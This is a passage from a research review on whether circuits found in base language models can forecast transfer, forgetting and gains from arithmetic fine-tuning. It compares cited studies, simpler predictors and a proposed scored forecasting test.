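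Someone could have used these circuits before fine-tuning to rank the networks by how fast they would learn subtraction, which is close to the forecast our team wants. But with only four networks, some other difference between the two pairs could explain why one pair learned faster. The study measured how quickly a network learns a new operation by practising it, while our team would also like to know whether subtraction improves when the model practises only addition.

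*MRKL Systems* (2022) tested transfer between arithmetic operations in a language model called Jurassic-X. After training on addition alone, the model was almost perfect on subtraction and multiplication. Training on division transferred much worse to those two operations, and models trained on other operations did not do very well on division. However, Jurassic-X passes the numbers to a calculator, so it only has to learn to find the numbers and the operation in the text. The experiment therefore shows that the skill of reading a problem can transfer almost completely between operations. When a fine-tuned model improves on an operation it never practised, the improvement may come entirely from better reading, and not from shared neurons for arithmetic.

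### Two-step problems

Problems that combine skills the model has learned separately are a harder case. Wang and colleagues used problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, for which the model must give only the final answer. Before fine-tuning, Pythia got 0.9% of these right.

That is much lower than its accuracy on the single steps would suggest. It solved 47% of additions and subtractions within 100 and 40% of multiplications and divisions. If a two-step problem required only that both steps succeed, and the steps were independent, accuracy should be about

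0.47 × 0.40 = 19%

The two-step problems may involve somewhat harder numbers, but the size of the gap suggests that Pythia mostly could not use the first result in the second step. Depth may be one obstacle, since the result of a single operation in Llama3-8B becomes readable only after the middle layers. If Pythia is similar, it has few layers left for a second operation. Examining the subtraction and multiplication circuits separately would not reveal this problem, because both can be complete and faithful even if nothing connects them in the right order.

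Wang and colleagues nevertheless asked whether the separate circuits predict the combined one. They merged the circuits for the two kinds of operation into a union circuit and compared it with the circuit they found for the two-step problems. These circuits shared 69 of their top 100 edges and 470 of their top 1,000. The researchers compare these figures with the 51 and 357 edges that the two separate circuits share with each other. It would be better to compare them with the overlap between the two-step circuit and each separate circuit, because most of the union's 69 matches could come from just one of them.

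They then used the union circuit to choose which five layers should receive a higher LoRA rank.

| Training method | Share of parameters trained | Accuracy on two-step problems |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA, rank 16 | 0.88% | 61.1% |
| Plain LoRA, rank 32 | 1.75% | 64.7% |
| Five random layers | 0.72% | 62.3% |
| Five layers from the union circuit | 0.72% | 65.5% |
| Five layers from the two-step circuit | 0.72% | 67.2% |

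Like the rest of CircuitLoRA, the union version probably requires finished runs, but only on the separate operations, not on two-step problems. This makes it more useful to a forecaster, because a team that had already trained its model on single operations could use those runs to plan the next one.

The benefit is uncertain. The accuracies are all multiples of 0.1%, which is consistent with a test of 1,000 problems. At that size, the lead of 3.2 points over random layers is about one and a half standard errors, and the lead of 0.8 points over rank-32 LoRA could easily be chance, although LoRA at that rank trains more than twice as many parameters. More importantly for our team, all the trained versions scored between 60% and 67%, including LoRA at rank 2. Fine-tuning added about 60 points, while the choice of layers changed the result by a few points, and nothing in the union circuit indicated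 that the gain would be so large.

### From sums to word problems

People usually want a model to be good at arithmetic so that it can use it in longer problems. Gangwar, Bhat and Kani (2025), in *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models*, fine-tuned small models on about 1.3 million synthetic calculations, then on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. They used two versions of the GSM8K training set, one with 6,961 problems and one with about 175,000 solutions written by a larger model. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K test problems the models solved with and without the arithmetic training.

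| Model | Small set only | Arithmetic, then small set | Large set only | Arithmetic, then large set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-Base | 7.7 | 10.5 | 17.5 | 21.4 |
| FlanT5-Large | 12.9 | 17.1 | 22.4 | 27.7 |
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 14.8 | 19.6 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 7.9 | 7.4 | 21.4 | 25.9 |
| GPT-2 Large | 8.5 | 7.1 | 19.9 | 24.3 |

Arithmetic training helped in eight of the ten comparisons. Memorised answers don't explain the gains, because removing the test's calculations from the training data (except those with single digits) hardly changed the results in the two models retrained without them. The two larger GPT-2 models did slightly worse after training on the small set. Their drops of 0.5 and 1.4 points could be chance, since the GSM8K test has only 1,319 problems, but GPT-2 Large also did worse on two of the three other word-problem sets.

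Gangwar and colleagues tested whether the models had become better at the calculations themselves by giving them a correct solution up to the point where a calculation was due and checking the next result. Accuracy on this test rose by an average of 11.7%, and it rose even for GPT-2 with the small set. The researchers suspect that heavy arithmetic practice made the GPT-2 models harder to adapt, and that 6,961 problems were too few to make up for it. Practising arithmetic for more than two passes did not help further and sometimes made the later results worse.

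A rough formula shows how calculation can improve while problem-solving does not:

P(solved) ≈ P(right plan) × cⁿ

Suppose a model solves a problem when it plans correctly and gets all n calculations right, each with accuracy c. With invented figures, a model that plans correctly 30% of the time and gets 80% of calculations right solves 0.30 × 0.8³ ≈ 15% of three-step problems. Raising c to 92% would raise this to 23%, but if the arithmetic training also lowered correct planning to 19%, the model would again solve only 15%. Finding a circuit for sums in the base model could at best help forecast c.

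Another experiment by Gangwar and colleagues is consistent with this. They added the synthetic calculations to a general instruction-tuning mixture for GPT-2 Large and removed an equal amount of other material. Accuracy rose from 30% to 47% on a set of mostly simple word problems but fell from 15.0% to 12.6% on GSM8K, whose problems need more steps. When they added the calculations without removing anything, accuracy improved on both.

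Planning includes collecting the right numbers. Zhao and colleagues extended 50 problems based on GSM8K with up to six extra clauses, each adding a number to the final sum. All ten open models they tested got worse as the problems grew longer. A common mistake was to leave out a number or count one twice, which better arithmetic neurons would not prevent.

Gangwar and colleagues always trained their models on word problems too, either after the arithmetic or alongside it. Their results therefore show that arithmetic practice can make training on word problems more effective, but not that arithmetic practice alone would help. Naganna and colleagues used much easier word problems than those in GSM8K, since each requires a single calculation and the model answers immediately. Even if neurons for sums turn out to transfer between formats, that would be weak evidence about GSM8K.

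### Which studies measured both

To test a forecast of transfer, researchers need to locate a mechanism in a base model, fine-tune that model, and test it on a skill that the fine-tuning did not cover. The studies of circuits and transfer each include only some of these steps.

| Study | Located a mechanism | Fine-tuned the model | Tested a skill it had not practised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naganna and colleagues | in the base models | no | no |
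| Wang and colleagues | before and after fine-tuning | yes | no |
| *MRKL Systems* | no | yes | other operations, with a calculator |
| Gangwar and colleagues | no | yes | only other collections of word problems |
| *Grokking Can Be Steered* | in small networks, before fine-tuning | yes | no, but measured how fast they learned new operations |
| Prakash and colleagues | in the base model, for entity tracking | yes, on arithmetic | entity tracking |

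Prakash and colleagues come closest for a pretrained model, but they knew the outcome in advance and did not look for an arithmetic circuit.

Llama-3.2-1B would be a good model to fill the gap, because Naganna and colleagues have already identified its shared neurons and its accuracy on multiplication differs widely between formats. A team could fine-tune it on multiplications in symbols only, once normally and once with the shared neurons frozen. If transfer depends on those neurons, the normal run should raise accuracy on word problems well above 48%, and freezing the neurons should remove most of that gain. If the model only learns to process symbols as it already processes code, freezing them should make little difference, and accuracy on symbols should level off near 73%.

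## Do base mechanisms predict which skills degrade?

Before fine-tuning, Pythia gets about 40% of multiplications and divisions right, and we want to know whether training on addition and subtraction will lower that figure. The simplest forecast from a base circuit is that an old skill is at risk if it shares components with the new one, because adjusting those components for the new task can harm the old skill. By this rule, multiplication is at slightly more risk than number sequences, since its circuit shares more edges with the circuit for addition and subtraction.

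The same overlap could equally be a reason to expect transfer, so we can't predict from the number of shared components alone whether a skill will improve or degrade.

### Shared components that help and shared components that hurt

A training step moves the weights against the gradient of the new task's loss (the measure of error that training reduces). To a first approximation, the step changes the loss on an old skill by

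change in old loss ≈ −η · (g_new · g_old)

where η is the learning rate and the two g's are the gradients of the two losses. Suppose that a shared component has only two weights, that η is 0.1, and that g_new is (2, 1).

| Gradient of the old skill | g_new · g_old | Change in old loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | −0.3 (the skill improves) |
| (−2, 1) | −3 | +0.3 (the skill gets worse) |

Both skills depend on the component, but the same step helps one and harms the other.

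Training on addition could help or harm subtraction through the heuristic neurons they share. A neuron that responds whenever the result ends in 8 would be useful for both 90 + 68 and 226 − 68, so training on addition would strengthen something that subtraction can use. But a neuron that responds whenever the first number ends in 6 and the second in 8 would have to favour answers ending in 4 for addition and 8 for subtraction. Training on addition alone would push it towards 4. A team that knew what the shared neurons respond to could therefore forecast better than one that only counted them, though nobody seems to have tried this.

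Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, worked out a similar result for a simplified network that represents each feature of its input as a direction and reads the answer from those directions. When the network trains on a new task, the change in the direction for feature i is proportional to

βᵢ − Σⱼ γⱼ · Cᵢⱼ

Here βᵢ measures how well feature i predicts the new answers, γⱼ how strongly the new task's read-out relies on feature j, and Cᵢⱼ how much features i and j are active together. If the new task never activates a feature, both terms are zero and the feature doesn't change (unless the optimizer also shrinks all weights, as many do). The features most at risk are those that the new task still activates but that have a different relationship to the new answers, or none.

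In experiments with five tasks in a row, forgetting was worst when every task activated all the features but needed only some of them. Extra layers made forgetting worse, and tasks with separate features interfered much less. Masip and colleagues think this difference in feature use explains why moderately similar tasks often interfere more than very similar or very different ones. Addition and multiplication may interfere in this way, because both activate whatever represents the two numbers but need different information from it.

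The evidence from language models is mixed. Li and colleagues found that greater overlap went with greater losses across the 24 pairs of tasks. They also tested a pair of similar tasks by fine-tuning four models to judge whether reviews in one collection were positive, then testing them on reviews from another. The two tasks shared between 17% and 45% of their important components, depending on the model. All four models improved on the second collection, and the one with the least overlap improved most.

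The forecast also depends on the size of the circuit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, when circuits included the top 5% of heads and MLPs, removing another task's circuit generally hurt a skill about as much as removing its own. A forecast based on circuits that large would flag nearly every skill as at risk. With only the top 1%, the addition circuit was specific to addition in most models. To identify which skills are at risk, our team should therefore use a very small circuit, or individual neurons, which overlap less between tasks.

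*Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Imanov, 2026) reports that gradient alignment predicts forgetting with a correlation of 0.87, but we should set its figures aside. The paper claims to have measured gradients and attention weights inside GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose weights are not public. It also contradicts itself, reporting first that the least similar tasks caused the most forgetting and later that greater similarity went with more forgetting.

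### An overlap that researchers could measure beforehand

The closest thing to a successful forecast of forgetting concerns facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes models that lose some old facts as they learn new ones. The new facts were about four kinds of subject, and the researchers measured how much the base model's internal representations of each kind overlapped with those of subjects it already knew. Ranking the four kinds by overlap gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how much the model forgot. Random identifier strings overlapped least with real names, and with them as subjects the model lost at most 4 percentage points on old facts, even after learning a million new ones.

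Four items can come in 24 orders, so a perfect match would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The researchers also used the overlap to explain forgetting they had already observed, so the match is not a scored forecast. Still, measuring the overlap required only the base model, whereas most studies in this field need more than that.

Their explanation includes the margin, which a circuit leaves out. The margin is the lead of the right answer's score over the next best. Forgetting should increase with the overlap and the learning rate, and decrease with the margin. Suppose Pythia prefers 84 for 12 × 7 by 5 points and 91 for 13 × 7 by only 0.2. The same disturbance could change the second answer but not the first. A model that gets 40% of multiplications right probably has many narrow margins, so our team should record the margins before training.

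Overlap in meaning and overlap in wording may also have different effects. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) reports that related concepts interfered with each other even when the researchers removed all shared words. Shared words, if anything, helped slightly. If the same holds for arithmetic, writing multiplication problems in a different style from the training data may not prevent fine-tuning from degrading performance on them.

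### Do the important heads change most?

A base circuit would also be useful if it showed where fine-tuning causes damage. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for this in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions. They applied supervised fine-tuning on science questions, then reinforcement learning. To find each model's circuit, they learned which attention heads they had to overwrite with activations from a different chemistry question to switch the model's answer.

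The base model's circuit contained 297 of its 576 heads. After supervised fine-tuning, the circuit had 265 heads and kept 52% of the base circuit, while after reinforcement learning it had 296 heads and kept 68%. The model trained with reinforcement learning also kept more of its earlier skills, such as common-sense reasoning and following instructions. Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting because it preserves more of the circuit.

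A random selection of 265 of the 576 heads would include 46% of the base circuit on average (265/576), or about 137 heads. The supervised model kept about 154. The reinforcement learning model kept about 202, compared with 153 expected by chance. Only the reinforcement learning result is far above chance, so the supervised model's 52% is weaker evidence that the base circuit survived than it appears. The researchers also ran the search separately for each model, so some heads may have dropped out only because the search is noisy.

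The order of training makes the comparison harder to interpret. If reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, as the researchers describe, then nearly 50 heads must have left the circuit during supervised training and returned afterwards. Either those heads never lost their function, or the search missed them in the supervised model. In either case, a head's absence from a circuit is weak evidence that fine-tuning destroyed it.

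The most important result for a forecaster is that a head's importance in the base model barely predicted how much its place in the circuit would shift during training. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured importance by disrupting each head in the base model and recording how much the log-probability of the answer fell. The correlation between this drop and the head's shift was −0.125 after supervised training and 0.022 after reinforcement learning.

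This result weakens the case for forecasting from base circuits, but it isn't conclusive. The correlation uses signed shifts, so it could be close to zero even if important heads moved a lot, some up and some down. The p-value of 0.12 for supervised training also implies a sample of about 155 heads, so the calculation probably left out many of the 576.

The study does not directly test the simple hypothesis either. The researchers identified a circuit for the chemistry questions they were training the model on, but not for any skill that degraded. They would have needed a circuit for a skill such as following instructions, so that they could compare its overlap with the chemistry circuit to how much the skill later degraded. They also studied only one model and only its attention heads. In arithmetic, the MLPs produce the answer, and a list of heads would not show damage to them.

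### Damaging a known circuit on purpose

Researchers can also start from a well-understood circuit and choose training data to break it. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, did this with indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Some attention heads in the circuit for this task copy the right name to the output. Others counteract these copying heads or make them attend less to the repeated name.

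In one set of corrupted training data, every sentence ended with the repeated name instead of the right one. After five passes through the data, the right name's average lead over the wrong one had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. The heads that had copied the right name now promoted the repeated one, and the heads that had counteracted them also reversed their effect.

In another set, the sentences ended with a random name that had not appeared before. The copying heads stopped copying, and Chhabra and colleagues traced this to earlier heads, which had started directing attention away from both names. A third set of corrupted data had no noticeable effect.

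Most of the damage fell within the circuit the researchers already knew, and they had designed the first two sets to disrupt particular heads in it. This makes the study somewhat like a forecast, although they reported no predictions about how large the damage would be. It is also an unusually easy case, because they trained the model on the prompts for the old skill with the wrong answers, so the gradients for the shared heads had to conflict. Our team will train on correct sums and wants to know how this affects products, where nobody has set up a conflict.

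### What arithmetic training harms

None of these studies involves arithmetic fine-tuning, and there seems to be no direct evidence that training a pretrained model on one operation harms another. There is, however, a clear case of training on one digit length harming another. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) describes a small network that could add three-digit numbers but lost much of that ability after further training on four-digit sums alone. The researchers then mixed shorter sums into the training data to prevent this.

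This result is hard to explain with any simple rule about overlap. Column-by-column addition works the same way for three digits as for four, so one would expect the two skills to share nearly everything, and training on either to push the shared components the same way. Perhaps the network had not learned a general procedure, or had learned only that every answer should now have the longer format.

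Arithmetic training can also harm skills that have little to do with numbers. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) used LoRA to teach Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that accepts text and images, to do written arithmetic one column at a time. An early version predicted ordinary text about as well as before (perplexity changed by 0.65%), but its score on a test of following explicit instructions fell by 16.4 points.

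A later version learned to call the column-by-column procedure during a conversation. It scored only 1.6 points below the base model on the GSM8K word problems used in development. Before testing it on 1,069 new problems, Mohsenvand predicted a loss of 1.5 points, and at most 4.5. The loss was 5.8 points. The model did worse both on problems where it called the arithmetic procedure and on those where it answered directly, so Mohsenvand attributes the loss to multi-step reasoning rather than arithmetic.

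That was a proper forecast of forgetting, and it failed. It didn't use a circuit, so its failure isn't evidence against forecasting from mechanisms. It does show how misleading a small development test can be, especially since this was the fifth version Mohsenvand had scored on the same problems.

Other studies found milder or more selective harm:

- *Overcoming Barriers to Skill Injection in Language Modeling* (2022) reports that DistilBERT, a small language model, became much worse at judging grammar after arithmetic training but could still mostly recognise sentences with the same meaning.
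- In *Learning Mathematical Rules with Large Language Models* (2024), a Llama 2 chat model lost only a little on general knowledge tests after it learned algebraic rules.
- In *Synthesis by Design* (2025), training on mathematics made a model worse at mathematics. Qwen-2-7B fell from 46.2% to 39.7% on competition problems.

*Where Should LoRA Go?* (2026) fine-tuned two small models on the same general conversations. Qwen3.5-0.8B lost up to 16.0 points on GSM8K, while Falcon-H1-0.5B gained up to 10.9. The training data alone cannot explain this difference. Much of it must come from the base models, so a good account of the base model could help predict it. The effect also depends on which weights are trained. After training on code, the Qwen model lost 21.9 points on GSM8K when LoRA covered all layers and 11.3 when it covered only attention.

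### Lost, or no longer triggered?

A fall in multiplication accuracy can have two causes. Fine-tuning may have damaged the components that multiply, or it may have left them intact while "12 × 7 =" no longer activates them. The wrong answers give some evidence of which happened. If the fine-tuned Pythia answers 19, it is probably adding 12 and 7, and its ability to multiply may be unharmed. If it answers 82, it is more likely to be multiplying badly.

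*Synthesis by Design* may describe an intact skill that goes unused. On 9.1% of all the competition problems, Qwen-2-7B succeeded before fine-tuning and failed afterwards. The base model tended to write longer answers and draw on background knowledge, and the researchers suspect that fine-tuning suppressed this habit. They did not test whether the fine-tuned model still had this knowledge.

The usual way to test whether a model has lost a skill is to retrain it briefly on that skill. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. The researchers then retrained the model on half of the old task's data, tested it on the other half, and concluded that it had not really lost its knowledge.

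This test works for facts because learning one person's home town does not reveal another's. It is less convincing for arithmetic because a model that had completely forgotten how to multiply could learn a general method from half of the problems and then solve the other half. Our team would need a control, such as the one used by Jain and colleagues, who compared how fast a model relearned a skill with how fast a model that had never had the skill learned it.

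When Chhabra and colleagues retrained their damaged models on correct sentences, the same heads soon resumed their original functions, more strongly than before. The same happened in a task where GPT-2 has to complete a date with a later year. The return of the same heads suggests that something had survived the damage, but without a control we can't tell how much of the recovery was relearning.

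In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) used a test that needs no retraining on the old skill. They taught a small transformer facts about two groups of invented people, with each group's answers (home towns, employers and so on) drawn from a separate list. Then they trained it on new people whose answers all came from the second list. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered even though the model never saw those people again, and then slowly declined.

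To explain this, they split the change in the scores for each old fact into two parts:

change in scores = average change over all old facts + remainder

Subtracting the average change removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. All the new answers came from one list, so training had pushed every fact in the same direction, towards that list. The old facts were still there, but the answers on that list outscored them. The slow decline came from the rest of the change, which differs from fact to fact and erases the old facts.

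They then tried something similar in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model. From the change in each weight matrix, they removed the single direction that accounted for most of it. This brought back most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. (It also cost the model some of the new facts.)

Without this edit, recall of the old facts recovered only when the new answers were random. It kept declining when the new facts were about real products, whose type hints at the manufacturer. Palit and colleagues think the shared push remains as long as it helps with the new answers.

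Arithmetic fine-tuning may resemble the products more than the random answers. Sums and differences of numbers up to 300 never exceed 600, while products can be far larger, so training could bias Pythia towards small answers in general. This bias would remain useful throughout training, and it might hide the model's ability to multiply without erasing it. If so, accuracy should fall most on problems with large products, and removing the main direction of each weight change should restore it. A team could make this forecast from the range of answers in its training data, without finding a circuit. Which individual problems the model permanently gets worse at would depend more on overlap and margins in the base model.

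LoRA makes it easy to confuse the two kinds of loss. Mohsenvand showed that switching off the added matrices restores the base model exactly. But this is true by construction, and it doesn't show whether multiplication still works while the matrices are switched on.

Cross-model activation patching would be more informative. On "12 × 7 =", our team could copy the outputs of the heads that fetch the numbers and the operator from the base model into the fine-tuned one. If the fine-tuned model then answered 84 again, its later MLPs would still be able to multiply, and the fault would lie in their inputs. If it did not, the MLPs themselves would be the most likely cause. The copied heads must act before the base model computes the answer, or the patch may insert the answer itself.

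## Do mechanisms forecast better than cheaper measurements?

Finding a circuit takes time and expertise, so it is worth doing for a forecast only if it improves on simpler measurements. The simplest is the base model's accuracy, which can forecast the results of arithmetic fine-tuning well. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia on five ranges of addition and subtraction, and ranking the ranges by accuracy gives the same order before and after fine-tuning.

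Suppose our team had already fine-tuned Pythia on sums within 200 (from 24.9% to 90.5%) and within 400 (from 12.2% to 75.3%). Within 300, Pythia starts at 18.3%. A straight line between the two known results gives

75.3 + (18.3 − 12.2)/(24.9 − 12.2) × (90.5 − 75.3) = 82.6%

The actual result was 79.2%, so this forecast would have been off by only 3.4 points. The same line does worse on another skill, number sequences. Pythia started at 15.7% and reached 91.5%, 12 points above the line's forecast of 79.5%. A circuit could improve the forecast more there, because starting accuracy does not show how hard a skill is to learn.

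### Forecasts from the data and a short run

In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt to forecast fine-tuning results without circuits. They created more than 1,300 versions of public instruction-following datasets, for example by taking subsets of 500 to 25,000 examples or mislabelling up to 20% of them. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each version with LoRA and measured its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, averaging each result over three random seeds.

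For each run, the researchers recorded 24 features. Fourteen describe the dataset, such as its size, its share of near-duplicates and how well the base model predicts its text. The other ten come from a probe run of 100 training steps and include how steadily the loss falls and how much the model's score drops on an unrelated task. The researchers trained a set of decision trees on some of the runs to predict the final score from these features, then tested it on other runs. The table compares its root mean square error, in percentage points, with that of simpler forecasts.

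| What the forecast used | Error | Forecasts within 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in the probe run, extrapolated in a straight line | 7.43 | 33% |
| How well the base model predicts the training text | 6.58 | 33% |
| The 14 dataset features | 3.50 | 49% |
| The 10 probe features | 3.38 | 56% |
| Only the rate at which the loss fell in the probe run | 3.33 | 68% |
| Results from fine-tuning smaller models | 2.11 | 86% |
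| All 24 features | 1.47 | 95% |

An error of 1.5 points is impressive, but the final scores varied unusually widely. The reported figures imply a standard deviation of about 17 points. More than half of the test runs ended below 50%, and one ended at 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The method is therefore largely predicting whether bad data will ruin a run, but our team already has clean problems with correct answers and wants to know how much they will help.

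The test may also have been generous. The researchers divided individual runs between training and testing, so versions of the same dataset could be in both groups. (They give the size of the test set as 370 runs, but the percentages they report fit 268.)

The method also requires many finished runs. Luo and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each base model. The predictor's error was 5.02 points with 400 runs of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 3.75 points with 450 runs of a much smaller Qwen model. The Qwen error was only slightly lower than the 4.00 points from fine-tuning other small models. Our team has no such collection of Pythia runs.

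*TuneAhead* does not forecast arithmetic. It predicts scores on a test of truthfulness, a summarisation task and MMLU. Its finest breakdown has seven groups of subjects, one of which combines mathematics with computer science, physics and biology. However, our team could easily borrow one of its probe features by training Pythia on addition for a few dozen steps, then testing whether its accuracy on multiplication has started to fall.

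### Which errors a longer probe run can remove

A longer probe run should give a better forecast, but only up to a point. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, split the expected squared error of the best possible forecast after c training steps into two parts:

squared error = floor + K · c^(−α)

The floor is the error that would remain after watching the whole run. More probing reduces the rest, and α sets how quickly. In an invented example, the floor is 4 and the removable part after 100 steps is 21, so the total is 25 and the typical error is its square root, 5 points. If α is 0.5, a probe run four times as long halves the removable part and lowers the typical error to 3.8 points. If α is 1, the typical error falls to 3.0 points. No probe run could lower it below 2 points, the square root of the floor.

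The researchers sort tasks by these quantities. When the task is to judge whether a review is positive, the removable part vanishes so quickly that features of the data and base model are nearly enough for a forecast. When labels are very noisy, the floor is high and short probe runs hardly help. GSM8K has a low floor but a small α, because training can stay on a plateau for a long time before accuracy rises. Short probe runs therefore give unstable forecasts. GSM8K is the only test of arithmetic in the studies described here, and its score also depends on reading and planning because it consists of word problems.

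This result is not evidence that circuits can forecast well where short probe runs fail. The researchers estimated the uncertainty from 1,500 runs for each task and probe length, and these runs differed only in random factors such as the order of the examples. All the runs started from the same base model, and therefore from the same circuit, so the circuit could not explain why one run did better than another. A circuit could still help predict the average over many seeds, or differences between skills and between models.

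The evidence for the formula is also weaker than you would expect from the number of runs. The researchers adjusted their measure of uncertainty so that it could not rise as the probe run got longer, which guarantees part of the pattern they expected.

Their analysis does give a useful condition for any new measurement. A probe run can improve a forecast only if it provides information about the outcome that the earlier measurements lack. The same applies to a circuit. In terms of mutual information, a circuit can help only if

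I(outcome; circuit | base accuracy, data, probe run) > 0

The bar means "given these measurements", so a circuit could predict transfer quite well on its own and still add nothing to the forecast of a team that has already made a probe run.

### Measurements of the base model

In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) tested measurements that need no fine-tuning. They continued pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model in 50 ways, varying the data and the training objective, and then fine-tuned every version. For each of the 1,225 possible pairs of versions, they used the measurements to predict which would do better after fine-tuning.

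The usual measure of a pretrained model is perplexity, which is low when the model predicts ordinary text well. Choosing the version with lower perplexity was right in only 33% to 38% of the pairs, depending on the task, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This is probably because some versions were trained to fill gaps in a text instead of predicting the next token, which can help fine-tuning without improving ordinary perplexity. Choosing by perplexity on gap filling was right in 61% to 70% of the pairs.

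Testing each version on the task itself before fine-tuning, with a few solved examples in the prompt, was not a reliable guide either. The version that scored higher also did better after fine-tuning in 57% of pairs for common-sense reasoning, 77% for answering questions from supplied documents, and 47% for answering questions from memory. Base accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to which of several models will do best, even if it is a good guide to which arithmetic skills will do well in one model.

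A classifier that combined five measurements was right in 73% to 75% of pairs. Its accuracy was close to chance for pairs with the most similar results and about 90% for those with the most different results. Zeng and colleagues used separate models for training and testing, so the classifier could not benefit from having seen a model before. None of their tasks was arithmetic, and each score is an average over several datasets.

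Zhang and colleagues come closest to forecasting transfer from inside the base model, in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*. They took the 100 sparse-autoencoder features that shifted most when the prompt included worked mathematics solutions. They then scored each other subject by how strongly its questions activate those features, or by how much its worked examples shift them. A subject with a high score should be more affected by mathematics training.

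They fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on 817 mathematics problems and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In all three models, the score's correlation with the change in accuracy across subjects was above 0.7. Chance alone would rarely produce such a correlation across MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, but a correlation of 0.7 accounts for only about half of the variation (0.7² = 0.49). The features are not a circuit, and the score may mostly reflect how mathematical each subject is, which someone could judge by reading a few questions. For our team, the equivalent would be a score that predicts transfer from addition to subtraction better than their obvious similarity does.

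### The missing test

No one seems to have registered a circuit-based forecast of arithmetic fine-tuning and then scored it. Such a test could go as follows:

1. Choose about ten open base models from different families that solve some but not all of the problems. Choose skills that differ in operation, number of digits, carries and format (symbols, words or code).
2. Record each model's accuracy on each skill, using the prompts that will also serve for the final test.
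3. Find a circuit for each skill in each base model, with the same search method and cut-off throughout.
4. Write down the predicted gains, transfer and losses, with a probability for each, and publish them before training.
5. Fine-tune each model on one operation at a time, with at least three random seeds, and average the results.
6. Compare the forecasts with others that use only base accuracy, data similarity and a probe run.

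Step 2 needs more test problems than most studies use. With n problems, the standard error of an accuracy p is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 40% accuracy, this is 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 problems and 0.5 with 10,000. A prediction that multiplication accuracy will fall by no more than two points is therefore hard to score with 1,000 problems. Extra arithmetic problems take almost no effort to generate.

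The predictions in step 4 should follow from what the circuit does. For instance, if a model seems to lack a heuristic for the last digit, the researchers could predict that strengthening its existing neurons will not fix errors in that digit. They should also choose the rule that turns a circuit into a probability before training. If they set the cut-off or decide what counts as an overlap afterward, they can make almost any result look like a success.

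The competing forecasts in step 6 need equal care. For base accuracy, the team could fit a line like the one above to nine models and apply it to the tenth. For data similarity, it could count how many properties the trained and tested skills share, such as operation, format and number of digits. A more refined version would compare the base model's internal representations of the two kinds of problem. *Frozen in Time* (2026) tried this for forgetting in a model of physical systems, where pretraining datasets with representations closer to the new task's seemed to suffer more interference. For the probe run, the team would train for about 50 steps, test every skill, and extrapolate the changes. (This differs from the probe run that Chen, Zhu and Wang used to locate components, because here the team measures accuracy directly.)

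It should then add the circuit to the best combination of these measurements and check whether the forecast improves. As a control, it could instead add a circuit for an unrelated skill, or a same-sized random set of components. If the control improves the forecast just as much, the improvement isn't due to the circuit's role in arithmetic.

The forecasting methods also differ in how much computation they need. Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning run on sums within 300 processed 16,000 examples. A probe run of 50 steps, with 32 problems per step, would process 1,600. An EAP-IG search with 1,000 pairs of prompts and five mixtures per pair needs at least 5,000 forward and backward passes, roughly a third of the full run. Finding circuits for all four operations would need at least 20,000, more than the fine-tuning itself. For a single run this short, our team would do better to fine-tune the model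 and look at the result. Circuits could save computation only for much longer runs, or if reused to forecast many runs.

### Scoring two forecasts

Mean absolute error is a simple score for predictions of size, such as a gain of 12 points. For probabilities, the usual choice is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the predicted probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

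Suppose the team fine-tunes one model on addition problems written in symbols. One forecast of the effects combines the cheaper measurements, and a second also uses a circuit. All figures in this example are invented.

| Event | Without circuit | With circuit | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction gains at least 5 points | 0.6 | 0.8 | yes |
| Multiplication loses at least 5 points | 0.3 | 0.1 | no |
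| Addition in words gains at least 5 points | 0.7 | 0.9 | yes |
| Addition of longer numbers gains at least 5 points | 0.5 | 0.3 | no |

The scores are

without circuit: (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.25)/4 = 0.148

with circuit: (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09)/4 = 0.038

The circuit clearly improved this forecast by increasing confidence in the correct predictions, although both forecasts favored the same outcome for three of the four events.

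Misplaced confidence worsens the score. If subtraction had not improved, the scores would have been 0.198 without the circuit and 0.188 with it, so one mistake would have removed nearly all of the circuit's advantage. If multiplication had also lost five points, the scores would have been 0.298 without the circuit and 0.388 with it, and the team would have done better to ignore the circuit. If the circuit had left all four probabilities unchanged, the score would have stayed the same and the team would have gained nothing from the search.

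### How many models the test needs

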